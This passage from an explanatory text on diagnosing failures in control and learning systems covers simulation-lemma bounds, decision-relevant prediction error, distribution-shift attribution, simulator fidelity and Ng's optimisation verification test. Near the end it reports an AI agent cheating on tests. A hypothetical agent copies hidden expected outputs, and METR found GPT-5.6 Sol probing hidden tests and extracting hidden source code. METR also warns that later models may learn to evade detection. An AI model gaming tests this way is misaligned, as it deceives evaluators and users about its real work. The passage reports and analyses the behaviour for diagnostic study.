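Errors would shrink, for example, in a tank whose outlet drains faster when the water is higher. Errors in random directions largely cancel out, so if existing errors stay the same size, ten independent errors of about 1 cm typically add up to about 3 cm.

Both tests cover only the action the system took, but its choice also depended on forecasts for the alternatives. Suppose the controller correctly forecasts a water level of 95 cm with the pump off but wrongly forecasts 96 cm with it on, because it has a wrong figure for the pump. It leaves the pump off and the water reaches 95 cm. The residual is zero, as in case c, but the policy picked the action with the better forecast, so the fault is in the forecast for pumping. The log for that hour can't show this error because the pump was off. To find it, the engineer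 has to run the pump from a similar level, or use a simulator that can return to the same state and try both actions.

### The simulation lemma

If these tests find a small error at each step, the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, limits how much such errors can distort the predicted long-run result of a policy.

The lemma assumes that the system receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The *value* of a situation is the expected total of these discounted rewards. With γ = 0.9, the value can't exceed 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

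We measure the predictive model's one-step errors with two numbers. The *reward error* is the largest gap between a predicted and a true reward. To get the *transition error*, we add up the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of every possible next situation, and take the largest such sum. If the true chance of rain is 50 percent and the forecast is 51 percent, the probabilities of rain and no rain are each off by 0.01, so the sum is 0.02.

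Let D be the largest gap between predicted and true value from any starting situation, with the same policy in both. Since value is the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next situation, there are three contributions to D:

1. The predicted reward now can be wrong by the reward error.
2. The probabilities of the next situation can be wrong. Half the transition error is probability that the forecast has moved from some situations to others. Moving it can change the value by at most 1/(1 − γ) per unit, and the effect comes one step later, so this adds at most γ × transition error / (2(1 − γ)).
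3. The predicted value of the next situation can be wrong by up to D, again one step later, which adds at most γD.

Therefore

D ≤ reward error + γ × transition error / (2(1 − γ)) + γD

Subtracting γD from both sides and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma:

D ≤ reward error / (1 − γ) + γ × transition error / (2(1 − γ)²)

With γ = 0.9 and a transition error of 0.02, the second term is 0.9 × 0.02 / (2 × 0.01) = 0.9, on a scale of 10. A reward error of 0.02 adds only 0.2. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the transition term grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which makes transition errors more serious than reward errors.

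For long horizons, the bound is too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the derivation lets the predictive model misplace more probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They track how much the predicted and true probabilities still overlap, which gives a bound that no one can improve without further assumptions:

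D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − reward error) / (1 − γ(1 − transition error/2))

| γ | Largest possible value | Transition error | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.4 | 18 | 6.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.02 | 99 | 49.7 |

The reward error is zero in every row. In the second row, the original bound is larger than any possible value. The new bound can be reached. For example, suppose the system is in a state where it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the predictive model assigns a 1 percent chance per step of moving to a state where the reward is always 0. With γ = 0.9, the true value is 10 and the predicted value is 9.17.

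Both versions hold the policy fixed. Lobel and Parr also show that if engineers optimise a policy on the faulty predictive model, that policy's true value falls short of the best policy's by at most twice the bound.

The transition error is a poor measure for quantities like a water level. A forecast of exactly 85.1 cm when the level will be 85.0 puts all its probability on the wrong value, so the transition error is 2, its maximum. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a version for systems without randomness that uses the distance between the forecast and the truth. This version requires that the system and the policy's reactions together don't enlarge errors faster than discounting shrinks them. Errors that grow 20 percent a step with γ = 0.9 would break this condition, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1.

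### Why the bound cannot attribute a failure

The lemma gives an upper limit on the damage from errors of a certain size, and the actual damage may be zero. It uses the largest error in any situation, including situations the system never enters. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives the value gap more exactly, as a discounted sum of one-step errors weighted by how often the policy visits each situation. If all the errors in the example above were in situations that made up 1 percent of the discounted visits, the limit would fall from 0.9 to 0.009.

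The bound also concerns average results under a fixed policy, whereas an investigator usually wants to explain one bad choice. If a predictive model overestimates the result of every action by 0.9, the ranking of the actions doesn't change, but overestimating the result of only one by 0.1 may be enough to make the policy choose it.

At best, the bound can show that small model errors can't fully explain a bad outcome. Suppose the predictive model forecasts an average value of 8 and the system achieves 5. A transition error of 0.02 can account for at most 0.9 points of the 3-point gap, so either the predictive model has much larger errors in some situations or something else contributed to the gap. Even this argument requires a limit on the error in every situation, which a finite log can't provide.

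### Equal errors with unequal consequences

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tests whether the size of a prediction error determines its effect. In its simulated grid, an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each situation. Six matter to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six are distractions, such as a colour and the position of a wandering object.

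The researchers built predictive models by adding noise to the true rules of the grid, which let them choose where the errors fell. The same planner, looking four steps ahead, chose actions using each model.

| Predictive model | Total error | Error on numbers that matter | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.020 | 0.000 | 97% |
| Noise only on the distractions | 0.151 | 0.000 | 97% |
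| Noise mainly on numbers that matter | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |

The last two total errors differ by less than 1 percent, but success differs by 60 points. The third column is what the researchers call *decision-relevant prediction error*. It is the average squared error over a ten-step forecast, counting only the numbers that affect the decision and weighting them by their effect on value. Across 55 predictive models, its rank correlation with success was −0.84, compared with −0.25 for total error. (A rank correlation of −1 would mean that more error always went with less success.)

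Even errors in numbers that matter did no harm when they were too small to put the agent or the key in the wrong grid cell. The tank has a similar threshold. A forecast 3 cm too low changes nothing when the water will reach 63 cm, but it leaves the pump off when the water will reach 91 cm.

Whether an error matters also depends on the task. In a second task, the colour showed which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard. Noise on the colour, which had been harmless in the first task, cut success from 97 to 82 percent. Similar noise on a feature that was still a distraction did no harm, although the predictive model with that noise had the larger total error.

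Averages can hide an error in a rare but critical event. One neural network learned from 12,000 random moves, which seldom included picking up the key. When the agent picked it up, the network predicted a value of only 0.19 for "carrying the key", and the door opened only above 0.5. Every plan that went through the door appeared to fail, so the agent never succeeded. The network's total error was no worse than that of some predictive models with which the agent succeeded 97 percent of the time.

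The new measure did not reliably rank the seven neural networks that the researchers trained. The table shows four of these networks, all trained on 20,000 moves.

| Training | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on everything | 0.145 | 0.076 | 75% |
| Extra weight on key and door events | 0.128 | 0.043 | 79% |
| Extra weight on numbers that matter | 0.111 | 0.020 | 35% |
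| Distractions left out | 0.102 | 0.011 | 4% |

The network with the lowest error on both measures was the worst for planning. Wang and colleagues explain that, without the distractions, its long forecasts drifted into situations unlike its training data. They had measured the errors on actions from a mixture of random and expert play, not on the actions the planner considered, so an investigator should include the planner's candidate actions in the test.

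The gain from giving key events extra weight is within the margin of error. The researchers also knew which numbers mattered because they had designed the grid, and their attempt to estimate this from data failed. The experiment is good evidence that equal errors can have very different effects, but it doesn't provide a ready-made measure for systems whose designers don't know which numbers matter.

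### Errors shared by all actions and errors in comparing them

Total error can also mislead, because planning means comparing actions. Suppose three actions would bring the tank to 80, 85 or 90 cm.

| Action | True level | Forecast by model A | Forecast by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 90 | 86 |
| 2 | 85 | 95 | 85 |
| 3 | 90 | 100 | 84 |
| Mean squared error | | 100 | 24 |

Model A's error is larger than B's but is the same for every action. If the aim is the lowest level, A leads to the right choice, action 1, and B to the worst, action 3. If the aim is to be as close as possible to 85, B leads to the right choice, action 2, while A leads to action 1 because 90 is its closest forecast to 85. Which component matters more therefore depends on the objective as well as the predictive model.

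*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies these two components in *latent world models*, which forecast a compressed numerical description of the future instead of the full image. A planner encodes an image of the goal in the same way and prefers actions whose forecasts are close to the encoded goal.

Their matched-candidate design obtains the outcomes that an ordinary log lacks. They ran 300 candidate action sequences in a simulator, restoring it to the same physical state before each one, and compared each forecast with the actual result. They did this from 256 starting states in each of four tasks: pushing a block, moving between two rooms, positioning a jointed arm and moving a cube.

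The mean squared error splits exactly into an error in the average forecast, which all the candidates share, and errors in how each candidate differs from that average. The researchers used the true outcomes to correct one component at a time. This is a form of *oracle substitution*, which replaces one part's output with the correct answer to see how much the whole improves. After each correction, they measured how well the planner's scores ranked the candidates and how good its top 30 candidates were.

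Four families of predictive models and four tasks gave 16 combinations. The shared error was the larger component in 14 of them. In six of those 14, correcting the differences between actions left more squared error than correcting the shared error did, but it improved both the ranking and the top 30 more. In the other ten of the 16 combinations, at least one of the comparisons was inconclusive.

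In a separate study of another predictive model, LeWorldModel, correcting the shared error was the better choice on block pushing and on one version of the arm task. The researchers in that study carried out the average of the selected actions. The two studies used different predictive models, candidates and evaluation methods, so we can't tell which difference caused the reversal. An engineer has to test both corrections on the system in question.

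The design can also show when better forecasts wouldn't help. The researchers replaced LeWorldModel's forecasts with encodings of what really happened and ranked the candidates again. The rank correlation with physical distance from the goal rose from 0.46 to 0.98 on the arm task and from 0.19 to 0.63 on block pushing, which means prediction had lost much of the useful ordering on those tasks. On the cube task the correlation stayed close to zero, so the fault was in the encoding or in the score that compared it with the goal.

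These corrections use knowledge of the future, so they work only as diagnostics. To look for a practical repair, Min and colleagues did 72 training runs covering six training objectives, four tasks and three random seeds. Some objectives improved forecasts of the differences between actions. On the arm task, one reduced the error in these forecasts by 8.4 percent compared with ordinary training of the same length. But in closed-loop tests, where the planner acts, observes the result and plans again, success changed by −2.3 points (interval −8.1 to 3.5). No objective produced a confirmed gain in planning over ordinary training.

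In block pushing, further training on ordinary squared error reduced the predicted differences between actions from 71 to 25 percent of their true size in forecasts 20 steps ahead, and planning success fell by 6.6 points. When the direction of an action's effect is uncertain, a model can lower its squared error by predicting a smaller effect, but this makes the actions harder to tell apart.

### Changed inputs or a changed relation

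A predictive model that has worked for months may start to fail for two reasons. Its inputs may have changed to include more of the cases it always predicted poorly. Or the relation between inputs and outcomes may have changed, so that the same input now leads to a different result. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a way to measure how much each change contributes to the failure.

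Suppose an engineer counts a forecast of the tank's rise as wrong if it is off by more than 5 cm. This year had more wet hours than last year, and a larger share of the forecasts for wet hours were wrong.

| Type of hour | Share last year | Share this year | Wrong last year | Wrong this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 80% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Wet | 20% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 8% | 26% |

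To divide the 18-point increase, the method compares both years on a common mix of inputs, which gives the most weight to inputs that were frequent in both. If p and q are an input's shares in the two years, its weight is pq/(p + q). The weights are 0.267 for dry hours and 0.150 for wet ones, which scale to 64 and 36 percent. On that mix, the error rate would be 0.64 × 5 + 0.36 × 20 = 10.4 percent with last year's forecasts and 0.64 × 5 + 0.36 × 40 = 17.6 percent with this year's.

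| Change | Error rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| From last year's inputs to the common mix | 8.0% to 10.4% | 2.4 points |
| From last year's relation to this year's, on the common mix | 10.4% to 17.6% | 7.2 points |
| From the common mix to this year's inputs | 17.6% to 26.0% | 8.4 points |

The changed relation accounts for 7.2 points and the changed inputs for 10.8. These figures depend on the choice of mix. The changed relation would account for 4 points with last year's mix and 12 with this year's. The method uses a common mix because some inputs may occur in only one of the years. If snow melted into the tank for the first time this year, those hours would have no earlier error rate to compare with, so the method puts them in the last row.

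Real data usually have too many input variables to sort into a table. Cai and colleagues instead train a classifier to guess which period each case came from, based on its inputs. They give more weight to cases that seem like they could have come from either period, then compare the two periods' weighted error rates. The method needs some recent cases with known outcomes, but fewer than training a new predictive model would.

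They tested it on census data by predicting whether people had jobs.

| Problem with the original training | Main source found | Repair | Accuracy on the target population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from West Virginia, used in Maryland, with education left out | Changed relation | Add education to the West Virginia data | 61% to 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under | Inputs rarely or never seen in training | Collect data from all ages | 66% to 73% |
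| Too many people aged 25 or under | Changed inputs, with more of the shift among ages already in the data | Give the existing data new weights | 69% to 80% |

The researchers created these problems themselves, so the tests show that the method can recover a known cause and that a different repair worked for each cause. Real shifts may be less clear-cut.

The Maryland case also shows that a "changed relation" can come from an observation error rather than a model error. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment. The data left out education, so people who looked identical in it had different chances of a job in the two states. Adding education restored the accuracy without any training data from Maryland.

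Fixing one source of error can also make the other worse. Cai and colleagues examined a training method that makes a classifier represent old and new satellite images similarly. The method reduced the loss from changed inputs but increased the loss from a changed relation between inputs and labels, and overall accuracy on the new images did not improve.

### When the predictive model is a test environment

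Engineers also use predictive models as simulators to test policies, as in Ng's helicopter controller example. When a policy fails in the simulator, the cause may be an error in the simulator.

*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) examines this problem in a project where the language model GPT-6.1 Sol managed two people in Cairo by chat. The model had 7,000 Egyptian pounds and five shifts to get as many USB desk lamps built as possible, and the workers built two. Ahmed and Khalil used the records to simulate the first two shifts, with another instance of the same model playing the workers, the shops and the rest of the city. That instance works from a file of facts, which records what the real workers saw and fills some gaps with values drawn at random from plausible ranges.

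One version of the simulation lemma weights each one-step error by how often the agent reaches that situation in the real city, then divides the error into three sources.

| Source | Meaning | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Too few observations of something the workers saw | Technicians missed a promised time in 3 of 5 cases | More observations of the same kind |
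| Coverage error | No observations at all | The stock of shops that nobody visited | Observing more of the city |
| Simulator bias | The simulator departs from the facts it was given | A shop fails to recommend a technician, although its entry says it should | Audits and changes to the simulator |

Estimation error can fall slowly. With 3 late jobs out of 5, the 90 percent interval for the true rate runs from 27 to 85 percent. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 10 points would take about 65 cases, or 13 more real-world attempts like this one.

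Coverage error depends on the agent, so a simulator that is accurate enough for one agent may be too inaccurate for another. In GPT-6.1 Sol's trials without hints about where to shop, about 67 percent of the simulator's log entries that named any business included only those that the real workers or the original manager had dealt with. Claude Opus 5.5 spent more of its trials among other businesses, so more of its score depended on guesses. The 67 percent also overstates coverage, because some facts about the known businesses were guesses too.

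When the simulator generated the workers' mistakes, it produced only minor ones, such as late reports, although the records included more serious ones. More real-world data would not remove bias like this. Ahmed and Khalil solved the problem by using ordinary code to pick at random when a worker made a mistake and what kind it was.

The audits compared each trial with the facts file, so they couldn't find errors in the file itself, and they missed one. The researchers had intended every technician to be late as often as the real ones, but the file allowed only one technician to be late. The simulator followed the file, and in the final round of GPT-6.1 Sol's trials, the technicians who did the wiring kept all 20 of their promised times. The researchers found the error by comparing how often setbacks occurred in the simulation and in the real records.

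Ahmed and Khalil estimated the effect of realistic lateness by replaying the trials in which the agent had received hints, where it averaged 9.2 lamps. Lateness would have lowered that average by about 0.04 lamps if each delay lasted 30 to 60 minutes, but by 1.2 to 2.3 if delays on the day of collection lasted about two hours. They did not measure the one-step errors, so they cannot use their lemma to quantify the simulator's overall accuracy. They also have no evidence that scores in the simulation predict how well an agent would do with real workers.

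A predictive model can correctly predict how often a policy fails and still be wrong about the cause. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran robot policies in seven learned predictive models and compared the failures with those in a reference environment, either a conventional simulator or a real robot. In one example, the robot dropped a cloth in the reference environment, but the predictive model showed it reaching for the basket. Both runs failed, but the reference run suggests a problem with the robot's grip, while the predicted run suggests a problem with its choice of target.

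On one set of simulated two-armed tasks, the predicted rates of planning and execution failures were off by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points. All seven predictive models were poor at showing which policies failed at which stage, including the model that best tracked the policies' success rates. The models also tended to miss the conditions under which a policy stops working. When a small change to the scene sharply reduced success in the reference environment, 95 percent of the models' responses understated the drop. Engineers who replay a failure in a predictive model should confirm the apparent cause on the robot before they change the policy.

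## Checking the policy and the objective it was given

If the observations and forecasts were right, the investigator next checks the choice of action and the objective behind it. In the tank example, the investigator can separate a policy error from an objective error by scoring both actions (pump on and pump off) under the objective as written. Most systems have too many possible actions to score them all. The investigator can instead find one action, or one complete run, that people agree is better than what the system did, and check whether the objective also gives it a better score.

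### The helicopter diagnostic

Ng worked out this comparison for a small helicopter that flies itself. The engineers build a simulator, choose a cost function, and run a reinforcement learning algorithm to find the controller with the lowest cost in simulation. The cost is the squared distance between the helicopter's actual and desired positions. If this controller flies much worse than a human pilot, the engineers could improve the simulator, change the cost function or change the learning algorithm, but any of these could take years. In *MachineLearning-Lecture11*, which covers the same material, Ng warned that someone could write a six-year doctoral thesis on a better helicopter simulator and gain nothing if the fault was elsewhere.

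The controller should fly well if the simulator is accurate, the algorithm really minimises the cost in simulation, and a low cost really means good flight. Since it flies badly, at least one of these assumptions is false. Two checks, in this order, narrow it down:

1. Fly the controller in the simulator. If it flies well there but badly in reality, suspect the simulator.
2. If it also flies badly in the simulator, compare its cost with the human pilot's. If the pilot's cost is lower, the learning algorithm failed to minimise the cost. If the pilot's cost is the same or higher, the cost function is wrong.

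Suppose the pilot stays 2 metres from the desired position, for a cost of 4, and the controller stays 3 metres away, for a cost of 9. The pilot has shown that a lower cost was possible, so the algorithm made a policy error by missing a solution that was better by its own measure.

In the reverse case, the pilot's cost is 9 and the controller's is 4, but everyone watching thinks the pilot flies better. The controller may be holding its position with violent jerks, which a cost based only on position doesn't measure. More training could lower the controller's cost to 3 without making the flight any smoother, so the engineers need to change the cost function.

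| Controller's flight in the simulator | Pilot's cost | Controller's cost | Part to suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Not needed | Not needed | Simulator |
| Bad | 4 | 9 | Learning algorithm |
| Bad | 9 | 4 | Cost function |

People have to judge whether the controller "flies well" by watching it, not by reading its cost. Otherwise the jerky controller, with its cost of 4, would pass the simulator check, and the engineers would start improving a simulator that may not be at fault.

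The simulator check also depends on the earlier checks of the observations. A faulty position sensor or a worn motor on the real helicopter could make a controller fly well in simulation and badly outdoors, even if the simulator were accurate. When a student asked what had been wrong with the helicopter, Ng replied that the problem changed all the time but was "quite often" the simulator, because helicopters are very hard to simulate accurately.

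### The same test for any system that searches

In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a guide for practitioners, Ng (2022) calls the cost comparison the *optimisation verification test* and extends it to any system that scores possible outputs and searches for the one with the highest score. A speech recogniser, for example, may score each sentence by its estimated probability given the recording. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word sequences alone, so the system can't score every sentence and uses a shortcut such as *beam search*, which keeps only the best few candidates at each stage.

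Suppose someone says "I love machine learning" and the system transcribes it as "I love robots". The investigator calculates the system's score for each sentence. If the correct sentence has the higher score, the search failed to find it. If its score is the same or lower, the scoring is at fault, because choosing the highest-scoring sentence would not reliably give the correct one.

Repeating this for every error in a test set shows where work is likely to help. In Ng's example, the scoring is at fault in 95 percent of errors and the search in 5 percent, so even a perfect search could remove only about 5 percent of the errors.

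The reference can also come from another system. Ng describes a spam filter trained with logistic regression that wrongly blocks 2 percent of good email and lets through 2 percent of spam. Another type of classifier blocks only 0.01 percent of good email but lets through 10 percent of spam. It performs better overall because losing good email is worse than receiving spam. The team would still like to use logistic regression because it needs less computing.

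The team can put the other classifier's parameters into the objective that logistic regression is meant to maximise. If those parameters score higher than the ones found in training, training stopped short of the maximum, and running it longer may help. Otherwise the objective is wrong, because the worse filter scores at least as high on it as the better one. In the lecture, Ng says people with a faulty objective very often try to fix the problem with more and more elaborate optimisation algorithms.

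Later studies have used the test to count errors of each kind. *Search errors* occur when the system fails to find an output that scores higher by its own measure. *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (2021) tested neural networks on symbolic mathematics. In 91.6 percent of failures, the reference answer scored lower than the system's top candidate, so a perfect search would not have found it. When the system could submit ten candidates instead of one, the figure was 65.2 percent. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) reports search errors of 1 percent or less and far more scoring errors.

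Both studies may overstate how often the scoring alone was at fault. A mathematical answer can often be written in several equivalent ways, and a correct version other than the reference might have had the highest score. The speech researchers counted a search error only when the correct sentence scored higher than the output. The search may have missed other sentences that scored higher than the output, but the researchers could not count these because they did not know the highest possible score.

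In machine translation, failing to find the highest-scoring output can lead to a better translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search, which may be too slow for everyday use, to find the translation that a system scored highest. This was often an empty translation, which helps explain why translations had become worse when engineers widened the beam search. A wider search made fewer search errors and so came closer to the highest-scoring output, but that output was a bad translation.

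*Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding in Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2022) found the same decline in translation but not in grammar correction, where quality levelled off once the search kept about ten candidates. Both tasks used the same type of neural network. The study attributes the difference to uncertainty, which is higher in translation because a sentence can have many good translations.

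A search error therefore does not prove that the scoring is sound. Suppose the speech recogniser gives these scores:

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| "I love robots" (the system's output) | 5 |
| "I love machine learning" (correct) | 6 |
| "I love" | 8 |

The correct sentence has a higher score than the output, so by this test the search is at fault. But a perfect search would return "I love", which is also wrong. Before building a better search, an engineer can run a much wider one on a sample of errors and see whether the results improve.

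### When the comparison misleads

The reference has to be better than the system's result by some standard other than the cost function. Suppose a tired pilot's flight has a cost of 16 and the controller's has a cost of 9. Someone applying the diagnostic mechanically would conclude that the cost function is wrong, but the pilot may have flown worse. One safeguard is to have people compare recordings of the two flights without knowing the costs or which flight is which.

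The reference has to be better than the system's behavior, but it does not have to be the best possible. Ng gives the example of landing a helicopter with its engine off. The reward function might give −1,000 for a crash and, for a safe landing, a positive reward based on how smooth it was. If a pilot's landing is better than the controller's and earns a higher reward, the learning algorithm is at fault, even if an exceptional pilot could have earned more.

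But a comparison with a reference that is good rather than optimal can miss a fault. Suppose the pilot's cost is 9, the controller's is 4 and the lowest possible cost is 1. The cost function is wrong, because it assigns a lower cost to the controller's flight than to the pilot's better one. The learning algorithm is also at fault, because the controller's cost is well above the minimum, but a comparison with the pilot can't reveal this. If engineers correct only the cost function, the next controller may still fly badly.

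The system also has to be capable of producing the reference. A simple controller with a few adjustable settings may be unable to fly as the pilot does, whatever its settings. The pilot's lower cost would then come from the controller's design, and searching the settings more thoroughly wouldn't help.

The pilot and the controller should fly in the same conditions. Otherwise, harder conditions for the controller can make the learning algorithm appear to be at fault. For example, the pilot's cost might be 4 outdoors and 12 in a simulator with exaggerated gusts. A controller with a cost of 9 in that simulator is doing well, even though its cost is higher than the pilot's outdoors. If a good pilot can fly the real helicopter but not the simulated one, that is evidence that the simulator is inaccurate, though an unfamiliar joystick could also be the cause.

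Finally, the procedure finds one fault at a time. If a controller flies well only in simulation, the engineers will work on the simulator before comparing any costs. After each repair, they should start again from the first check, because the cost function may also be wrong.

### Policy errors in a driving planner

In *C-TRAIL*, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of an automated driving planner into policy, model and mapping errors. The planner asks a language model where nearby vehicles are relative to its own car and estimates how reliable each answer is. It then simulates 50 possible continuations to choose an action, such as speeding up or turning left. The researchers tested it in simulated traffic and on recordings of real traffic on German highways (highD) and roundabouts (rounD).

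| Setting | Policy errors | Model errors | Mapping errors | Unsuccessful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway | 52.3% | 28.6% | 19.1% | 11.7% |
| highD | 50.8% | 30.4% | 18.8% | 14.3% |
| Simulated roundabout | 45.1% | 35.8% | 19.1% | 14.8% |
| rounD | 42.6% | 38.5% | 18.9% | 17.0% |
| Average | 47.7% | 33.3% | 19.0% | 14.5% |

The categories don't match the four families exactly. In the example of a policy error, the planner wavered between conflicting actions and accelerated towards a vehicle directly ahead. The example of a model error is an observation error in the sense used here, because the planner had filtered out an approaching vehicle and treated the lane as clear. A mapping error is a fault in execution. In one case, the language model's decision to turn left was correct, but the software turned it into a command to do nothing.

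Policy errors made up a larger share of failures on highways than at roundabouts, which Cui and colleagues attribute to the need for quick decisions at high speed. The difference may instead be due to model errors, which were more common at roundabouts. If the failures they classified were the unsuccessful attempts, policy errors were about as common at roundabouts as on highways. They occurred in 6.1 percent of all attempts on the simulated highway and 7.3 percent on highD, compared with 6.7 percent at the simulated roundabout and 7.2 percent on rounD (last column).

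The breakdown also doesn't include the number of failures or a rule for labelling them. An engineer could check individual labels with the optimisation verification test. For the car that accelerated towards another vehicle, this would mean rerunning the search on the saved scene with 5,000 continuations instead of 50. If the planner then slows down, the original search was too short. If it still accelerates, the fault is more likely to be in the predicted consequences or in the reward for each action.

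### A bad decision or bad luck

A sound decision can still end badly. Suppose running the pump costs 100, and leaving it off carries a 5 percent chance that heavy rain will take the tank over its limit and cause damage costing 1,000. The expected cost of leaving the pump off is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, so that is the better choice, although it will lead to damage one time in twenty. If the damage would cost 3,000, the expected cost rises to 150, and leaving the pump off is a policy error even when no heavy rain comes.

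An investigator should judge the decision by the information available at the time, including anything the system could have found out but didn't. Suppose the controller could pay 10 to consult a weather radar that shows for certain whether heavy rain is coming. If it always checked and ran the pump only when necessary, its expected cost would be 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 15. Leaving the pump off without checking would then be a policy error even with damage of only 1,000, because checking has a lower expected cost.

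One failure is weak evidence that a decision with a known risk was a bad one. If 20 independent decisions each have a 95 percent chance of success, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will fail. Among 100 such decisions, about five should fail. Ten or more will fail only about 3 percent of the time, so ten failures would be a good reason to investigate.

Fewer than ten failures would not show that everything was fine. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, twice the expected rate, only about 55 percent of samples of 100 would contain ten or more failures. The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent. Ten tanks flooded by the same storm are closer to one chance event than to ten.

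An unexpectedly high failure rate does not by itself show that the policy was at fault, because the forecast probabilities may have been wrong. The choice was a policy error only if a better action was available according to the system's own predictions, such as one with a 99 percent chance of success that was no worse in other respects.

### Wrong objective, wrong goal or lack of skill

A system can also fail because it learned the wrong goal even though it was given the right objective. Suppose that during training, the helicopter's desired position was always directly above a red landing marker. The controller could have learned to hover above the marker instead of at the position it was given. Both behaviours would have the same cost in training, so the training results can't distinguish them. The engineers then move the marker 30 metres away and leave the desired position where it was.

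| Explanation | Cost in training | Cost after moving the marker | Behaviour after moving the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | 4 | 4 | Holds the desired position with violent jerks |
| Wrong goal | 4 | About 900 | Hovers steadily above the marker |
| Lack of skill | 25 | 25 | Drifts around the desired position |

Suppose the pilot's cost is 9 throughout. If the controller was given the wrong objective, its cost is below 9 but it flies worse than the pilot. If it lacks skill, its cost is above 9 even in training.

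The wrong goal is easy to misdiagnose. After the marker moves, the pilot's cost is far lower than the controller's, so the helicopter diagnostic points to the learning algorithm. This is right in that training did not produce the intended behaviour. But the algorithm did achieve a low cost in the situations it was given, so running it for longer in the same situations would probably change little. Training needed to include situations where the marker and the desired position were in different places.

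To tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill, the investigator can change one feature of the situation at a time and see whether the behaviour follows it. A controller that flies smoothly to the marker wherever the investigator moves it clearly has the skill to hover. But the investigator has to think of moving the marker, and a controller that follows some other feature may just look clumsy until they guess which one.

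### When a system exploits a faulty score

A system can meet its objective by exploiting a faulty score and still fail its users. Suppose an AI agent has to repair a program, and a genuine repair would pass only nine of ten tests because one test is faulty. The agent finds the expected outputs in a hidden file and copies them, which passes all ten. The genuine repair is better but has the lower score, so the optimisation verification test indicates that the scoring is at fault.

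If the instructions prohibited reading hidden files, the agent also broke a rule it was given. This is a policy error when the agent is judged by its instructions, though not when it is judged by the score alone. An investigator should record both this error and the flaw in the test, because hiding the file more securely would fix the test without showing whether the agent would break a similar rule elsewhere.

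METR (2026) found such behaviour when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR was estimating the model's *50 percent time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallowed, to improve performance. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

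| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same evaluation. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

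METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This measures how often the model completes a task as intended, but it may understate the model's skill, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Any cheating METR missed would count as success and raise the estimate. Counting all cheating as success measures how often the model can pass the tests by any means, which is closer to what the scoring programs record than to what METR wanted to know.

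Discarding the attempts can bias the result. If the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't otherwise solve, discarding those attempts removes many of its likely failures. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the test suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

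METR relied on other evidence to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks. This evidence included the long-term trend in AI capabilities and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

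A useful next step would be to close the loopholes and rerun the same tasks. If the model then solved them honestly, it had the skill and didn't need the shortcut. If it failed, lack of skill would be a more likely explanation for the failure, but not necessarily for the cheating. METR notes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rerun should keep these the same.

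The rerun would not show where the tendency to cheat came from. Training may have rewarded similar shortcuts, which would mean the objective was faulty, or the model may have learned to pass tests by any means even though the training scores were sound. To tell which happened, investigators would have to examine the training tasks and how they were scored, which usually requires the developer's cooperation.

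METR warns that a later model that cheats less in tests may have learned to avoid detection, and that ruling this out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

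## When several parts are at fault

An investigator who checks every part of a pipeline may find more than one fault. The next step is to work out how much each fault contributes and which repairs would help. Repairing the fault that contributes most may not help the most, because the effect of one repair often depends on whether engineers have made the others.

### Correcting one part after another

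Min and colleagues used oracle substitution inside a predictive model, replacing an output with the correct answer. The method also works across a whole pipeline.

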